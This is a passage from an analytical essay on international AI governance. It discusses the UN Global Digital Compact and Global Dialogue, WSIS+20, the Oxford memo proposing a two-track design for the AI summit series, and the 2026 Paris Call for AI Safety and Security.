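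Radu's account of ICANN, in which the Commerce Department guided the private negotiators, is consistent with this and gives little support to the idea that AI companies will bind themselves out of goodwill. Dominique Hazaël-Massieux of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, also suggested a commercial motive. AI companies need the web as a source of material and a way to reach users, so they lose if they ruin it for the people who publish there. That might bring them to talks about how AI agents behave on websites, but is less likely to bring them to talks about anything else.

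Pisanty also warned against writing one set of rules for everything called AI. A program that models proteins and one that detects credit card fraud raise different problems, and existing rules on medical devices or public purchasing already cover some of them. Radu's remarks don't conflict with this, but she did not say which kinds of AI she meant.

Andrew Campling, a self-described internet standards and governance enthusiast, preferred to start from the lessons of social media rather than internet governance. In social media, a few dominant companies have little interest in multistakeholder projects unless they are profitable. He thought such companies would find a voluntary process easy to game, and that its results would be out of date by the time anyone agreed on them. He wanted two legal foundations instead: a duty of care, which makes a company responsible for protecting its users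 from harm, and the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act before they have proof of harm.

Campling's argument is the most direct challenge to Radu's belief in negotiated standards, though the two agree about market concentration. Her book already treats the platforms' power over their users as part of internet governance, so she could accept his diagnosis without giving up her field. His remedy, a duty of care, is also less certain to work than he implied. An article in the 2024 special issue that Radu co-edited found that Facebook users neither commented less nor became more positive in tone after a German law against hate speech on social media took effect. A duty of care is a different instrument, but the German result is a reason not to assume that a legal duty will change behaviour online.

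### The Global Digital Compact and WSIS+20

Drake also warned about the United Nations, where countries were discussing how to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. China and the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, were together asking for binding international commitments on AI, which he thought was hopeless in the near term.

The Compact provided for two bodies, which AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) traces to the recommendations of an advisory group that the Secretary-General had set up. The General Assembly created them by resolution on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence and publish an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss that report, compare their policies and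 look for ways to cooperate. The Dialogue cannot make rules, so Drake's prediction about binding commitments was correct, at least for the first round.

Governments were meanwhile conducting WSIS+20, a review of the World Summit on the Information Society 20 years after it ended. For a time it looked as if they would fail to agree, according to the Internet Society (2026), but on 17 December 2025 they adopted a text that reaffirmed the summit's goals. The text made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, whereas the General Assembly had previously renewed it for a fixed term. It also called for a stronger secretariat, more work between the yearly meetings and a separate track for governments.

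DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*, a review by the organisation that runs Germany's .de domain, describes the outcome as strengthening the multistakeholder model but very cautious about contested subjects, including the dominance of technology companies and the risks of AI. Permanence gives the forum no new authority, but it is still a gain because staff and supporters no longer have to campaign for the forum's survival.

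### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the same venue as the yearly WSIS Forum. The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI; the gaps between countries; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. Participants discussed the Scientific Panel's first report under these themes. ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, reports that Secretary-General António Guterres drew three main points from the report: the speed of AI development, the concentration of power, and the persuasiveness of falsehoods made with AI. The concentration of power was also the first of Radu's concerns at the forum a year earlier.

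The Salvadoran diplomat Egriselda López told UN News (2026) that the Dialogue was the first UN platform for discussing AI governance. The journalist Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the Scientific Panel, thought the UN was the right body to produce a common answer, but said the question was whether its Member States would act.

Just before the meeting, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argued that the Dialogue should learn from WSIS. They praised WSIS for including many kinds of participants, linking digital policy to development, avoiding a treaty and leaving technical standards to other bodies. They faulted it because little happened after the discussions, and they wanted the Dialogue to produce commitments and track whether anyone kept them. The Dialogue's next session is in New York in May 2027.

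Much of this is close to what Radu says about reusing the internet's experience. But her history gives a less flattering reason for the missing treaty. Governments were deadlocked over American control of the root, and that control lasted another 11 years. An AI process that avoids binding rules may likewise stay open and flexible, but it will tend to preserve the advantage of whichever countries and companies are ahead when it begins.

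Radu's main published assessment of the UN is in her book, where she writes that it gave excluded governments a place to object but did not change who was in charge. In their 2024 article, Radu, Nanni and Shahin observed that negotiations on a UN cybercrime convention and a Council of Europe convention on AI had made little progress, and that many important discussions seemed to have moved to "club" formats such as the G20. Negotiators finished both conventions later that year, but the observation about club formats has held up better, as Chatham House's hopes for the G20 suggest. Both the book and the article predate the Compact and the bodies it led to. The Oxford memo, which Radu co-signed, advises the AI summits to engage with the UN.

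### A framework within a year

UN bodies have continued to add soft law. Yuval Shany reports in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* that the Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights on 6 October 2026, without a vote. In Radu's classification, such a resolution is modelling, as are declarations and codes of conduct.

On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Independent oversight would go well beyond the Dialogue's mandate, because someone would have to judge whether governments or companies were complying. A year is also very short for this field. The Compact's two bodies took almost that long to set up after governments had agreed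 to them in principle, and neither can bind anyone. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the American and Chinese governments.

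## The Oxford memo on redesigning the AI summits

Governments also discuss AI outside the UN, at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. South Korea hosted the second in 2024, France the third in February 2025 and India the fourth in February 2026. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) proposes a way to reorganise the summits. The memo came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, and Radu is one of its 30 authors.

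Radu's part in the memo was probably small. It has four primary authors, five main co-authors and 21 secondary co-authors, and she is in the last group. According to a note, authorship "does not imply agreement with every recommendation", so the proposals are the group's, and her name on the memo doesn't show which of them she supports. Oxford Talks, the university's events listing, names her as a speaker at a discussion of the Bletchley AI safety summit on 26 October 2023, six days before it began, but doesn't record what anyone said. She is not among the 15 academics quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* on the summit's results.

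The memo drew on unusual knowledge of how the summits ran, but some of its authors were judging their own work. Henry de Zoete, a primary author, had led the British government's work on Bletchley and co-led its negotiations for Seoul. Past organisers attended a workshop that informed the memo. Other authors work at Chinese research institutes, and two work at Google DeepMind.

### Why Bletchley and Seoul produced agreements

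Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley. Ministers signed a declaration on the first day, and on the second a smaller group of leaders agreed a statement on safety testing. The Seoul summit, which Britain co-organised, kept the same guest list and format. There, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, made voluntary commitments to adopt safety frameworks. The first two summits also led to an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, later a co-author of the memo, and encouraged governments to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models.

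The memo gives three reasons for these results. The summits focused on "advanced AI", meaning systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, while the G7, the OECD and the UN dealt with AI in general. The summits were also held often enough to create deadlines. In Seoul, for example, companies promised to present their risk management frameworks in Paris. Finally, the presence of heads of government made companies take safety more seriously and strengthened their internal safety teams. The memo gives no evidence for this last effect.

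Robert Trager, the memo's senior author, had been more reserved in 2023. He wrote in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* that Bletchley seemed to have produced principles for cooperation without a roadmap. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes a polite but fundamental disagreement at Bletchley about what the problem with AI was. The memo's case is strongest if success means getting documents signed and institutes founded, since it is much harder to establish whether the summits made AI systems safer.

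The authors worried that each host improvised, choosing its own guests and topics, and that nobody was responsible for following up the last summit's promises. Britain had expertise in advanced AI that later hosts might lack. Paris was already taking a different approach, with more than 90 countries expected and separate tracks on subjects such as work and culture. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had linked France's plans to President Emmanuel Macron's wish for a European "third way" in AI, open enough to challenge the large American companies.

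Yet the memo argues that this freedom helped the summits succeed. A president who can shape a summit around national priorities has a reason to spend time on it and press others for commitments. Fixed rules would make the series more consistent, but might also make leaders care less about it. The memo therefore aims for moderate structure.

### The proposed design

The Oxford memo considers three possible scopes for the summit: the risks of advanced AI alone, its risks and opportunities, or AI in general, as in Paris. It recommends splitting the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would bring together a core group of countries and the leading AI companies to work on the governance of advanced AI. Track 2 would be a wider meeting on how advanced AI could serve the public interest. The memo recommends that any political declaration come from Track 1. Most of its other choices depend on this division.

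| Element | Options | Choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; bidding; regional rotation; joint hosting | Regions take turns, and Track 1 countries in the region bid | Bidders must show commitment and resources, and the summit still moves around the world |
| Secretariat | Host organises everything; small core team with host staff; independent permanent body | Small core team with host staff | Someone remembers earlier summits, without a large bureaucracy |
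| Participants | Host decides; fixed criteria; core group and guests; open to all | Core group in Track 1, wider attendance in Track 2 | A small group can reach agreement while others still take part |
| Agenda | Host decides; parallel workstreams; successive hosts plan together; steering committee | Three hosts and a Track 1 committee share a multi-year plan; the host sets Track 2 | Work continues between summits, and hosts keep some freedom |
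| Frequency | Yearly with working groups; about every six months; yearly with an interim meeting | Yearly with an interim meeting | Enough time to prepare, without losing touch with the technology |

The memo is cautious about creating a secretariat. Governments usually sign a treaty or agreement first, and the organisation they create then arranges the meetings, as with the UN climate conferences. With the AI summits, the meetings came first. Building an organisation afterwards takes little effort at the start but can require harder negotiations later. A permanent office inside an existing body would also raise questions of trust. The OECD, for instance, has experience of this work, but China is not a member.

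The sixth recommendation is regular engagement with the UN and with the international network of AI safety institutes. In early 2025 the network's members were the institutes or equivalent bodies of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and the European AI Office. The network would provide technical knowledge, and the UN would provide legitimacy because its membership is nearly universal. The summit organisers would coordinate dates with UN meetings, share information and pass on what they learned about advanced AI to the Global Dialogue. The memo advises against relying too heavily on the network, because China was outside it and might lose interest.

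Under the plan, preparations for a 2030 summit would begin in 2028. Track 1 countries from the region whose turn it was would submit bids, and the whole core group would vote. The winner would then work with the 2028 and 2029 hosts in a "troika" of previous, current and next hosts, and would have a year to learn from its predecessor.

After the 2029 summit, the steering committee would update the multi-year plan and set the Track 1 agenda, while the next host prepared Track 2. The core secretariat would keep track of earlier promises by governments and companies. At the interim meeting, ministers and technical experts from the core group would check progress on those promises, discuss an interim version of the scientific report and prepare proposals for the next summit. After that summit, the host would stay in the troika for another year to help its successor.

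The committee sets the Track 1 agenda, but the host keeps "final authority" over what its summit delivers. This is the weak point in the sequence, because a host that disliked the committee's priorities could presumably allow the discussion and then leave the subject out of the results. The Oxford memo doesn't explain what would happen then.

### Sixteen members

The Oxford memo suggests 16 possible members for Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. All 16 attended the Bletchley summit, as did 13 countries that are not on the list, including Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Switzerland.

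The list is heavily European, with places for the EU, five of its member states and Britain. It has no African or Latin American country. This gap conflicts with the hosting plan, under which the summit would rotate between regions but only Track 1 countries could host. Kenya is the oddest omission, as it belonged to the network of safety institutes. The suggested criteria, such as national AI capabilities, expert talent and "established or developing" regulation, are too loose to explain why some countries are included and others are not.

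The argument for a small group is that large ones get stuck or settle for weak texts. This is plausible for tasks such as comparing test results, which matter most to the few countries with leading developers. But the Paris summit showed that size was not the only obstacle. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration. The United States and Britain refused, for very different reasons. Both would be in Track 1, so a smaller meeting would have contained the same disagreement. The plan might have done more to address Britain's complaint that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance", the subject Track 1 is meant to handle.

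The Oxford memo anticipates the objection that "a small club of rich countries" would be deciding for everyone else. It answers that Track 2 would be open to more countries, and that poorer countries already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. The second point is hard to reconcile with the memo's justification for the summit series, which is that no other forum is dedicated to advanced AI. If that is right, a country outside Track 1 would have no comparable place to influence decisions on the most powerful systems, however many seats it had elsewhere. By comparison, the first UN Global Dialogue drew more than 170 countries, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service.

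The role of companies is also unclear. In the summary, the authors propose adding leading AI companies to Track 1, and say they could be observers if only countries can be members. The discussion of participation describes companies only as observers, but the conclusion includes them in the core group for "in-depth discussions and decision-making". The difference matters because Track 1 members would sit on the steering committee, which could propose whom to invite to Track 2. However, the authors say countries would decide the Track 1 agenda, which suggests they did not intend companies to have an equal vote.

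There are good reasons to include the companies, which build the systems and would have to carry out much of what a summit agreed. The philosopher Carissa Véliz took a harder line after Bletchley, telling the university that technology executives cannot regulate themselves because of their financial interest and should have had less prominence. Observer status would partly meet her objection. The place of campaign groups and independent researchers is even less certain. The memo calls their views essential and points to the open working groups in France, but guarantees them no seat in either track.

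Other critics object to focusing on frontier AI or on risk. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in 2023 that concentrating on frontier AI meant ignoring a decade of research on harms that people already suffered. An article on eTrade for all, a trade and development website, argued that the Paris summit succeeded because it moved from Bletchley's focus on risk towards innovation and the public good. These are criticisms of the summits, but they also apply to the memo's central recommendation.

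The Oxford memo concedes that a separate track might divide AI governance artificially. It still maintains that the risks of advanced AI are distinctive enough to justify one, and it offers Track 2 as the place for public benefits and wider social effects. This partly answers the article on Paris. It answers Mittelstadt less fully, because both tracks are about advanced AI, so neither would cover an older, simpler program that wrongly denies someone a loan.

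### What the later hosts did

Velasco and colleagues published the memo on 3 February 2025, about a week before the Paris summit, when it was too late to change the format. They wanted governments to choose the next three hosts and start building a secretariat in the following months. They had more contact with the organisers of the next summit. In October 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reported that it had held an official preparatory event in New Delhi, where Trager and de Zoete met senior Indian officials. However, no source links any feature of a later summit to the memo.

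India held its summit a year after Paris, keeping to the annual schedule. The agenda was much closer to Track 2 than Track 1. According to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), ministers and officials from dozens of countries discussed AI's role in development under the theme "people, planet, and progress". It was the first major AI summit in the Global South, which fit the memo's aim of more geographic variety. But the summit did not make advanced AI its main theme, as the memo had recommended it should.

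At the same plenary, Switzerland pledged to host the next summit in Geneva, according to Digital Watch. This departs from the memo's hosting plan, because Switzerland is not on the Track 1 list and made its pledge 16 months before the summit instead of two years. There is also no sign that a core group of countries voted between competing bids. But the memo also calls for neutral venues, so that rival AI powers will attend. Geneva fits that aim well, which is a reason to doubt the rule that only leading AI countries should host.

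The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, more than a year after the one in New Delhi, so it breaks the annual schedule. The Swiss government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and the reliable and responsible use of AI. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the budget is nearly six million Swiss francs and that Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will carry out the government's plans. This looks like the old model, with a national team preparing a national programme. No shared secretariat or multi-year plan is visible.

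Successive hosts do cooperate, but less closely than they would in a troika, in which three hosts would plan an agenda together. The Wire reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-hosted the Paris summit. In October 2026 the Swiss president called India a key partner for Geneva, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership*. France and India had arranged their partnership before the memo appeared.

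Links with the UN have grown, although mostly through personal contact. Secretary-General Guterres attended the New Delhi summit. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the Geneva dates at the first Global Dialogue and said there that Switzerland wanted to involve developing countries and connect rule-making better with science and practice. The Dialogue meets again in New York a month before the Geneva summit. That would make it easy to pass its results to the summit, but the timing may be a coincidence.

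### The Paris Call

The clearest return to advanced AI came outside the summit series. On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), though its list omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

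The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. They would support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format. They recognised that the network of safety institutes, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, could help make test results comparable. They listed the Seoul commitments among the work they were building on, but not the Paris or New Delhi summits.

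This resembles Track 1 in its subject and in having companies sign beside governments. It also fell between two annual summits, as an interim meeting would. But the host was neither India nor Switzerland, and only five of the nine governments that signed are in the memo's core group of 16: Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports criticism from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) that the declaration, which sets no shared limits on risk, lacks teeth.

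Bengio and Nicolas Miailhe, who like Radu were secondary co-authors of the memo, signed the Paris Call on behalf of their own organisations. Charles Martinet, a primary author, was head of policy at CeSIA when the memo appeared. These links don't show that the memo shaped the Call, since all three had also worked on AI safety policy for other organisations.

The annual schedule held for one summit and then slipped. Contact with the UN and the network has continued, but without the regular arrangements the authors wanted. The proposals for a core group, competitive bidding and a shared secretariat have not visibly been taken up. Geneva could still create a separate track for advanced AI, or make a lasting arrangement with India and the following host, so it is too early to judge those parts of the plan.

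The case for such a track has changed since January 2025, when the memo could argue that advanced AI had no other dedicated forum. By November 2026 leaders had discussed AI at a G7 meeting in Evian and at the UN Security Council, and after the Paris Call Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). If Britain succeeds, the G20, which already includes the United States and China, could take on much of the work the memo reserved for Track 1.
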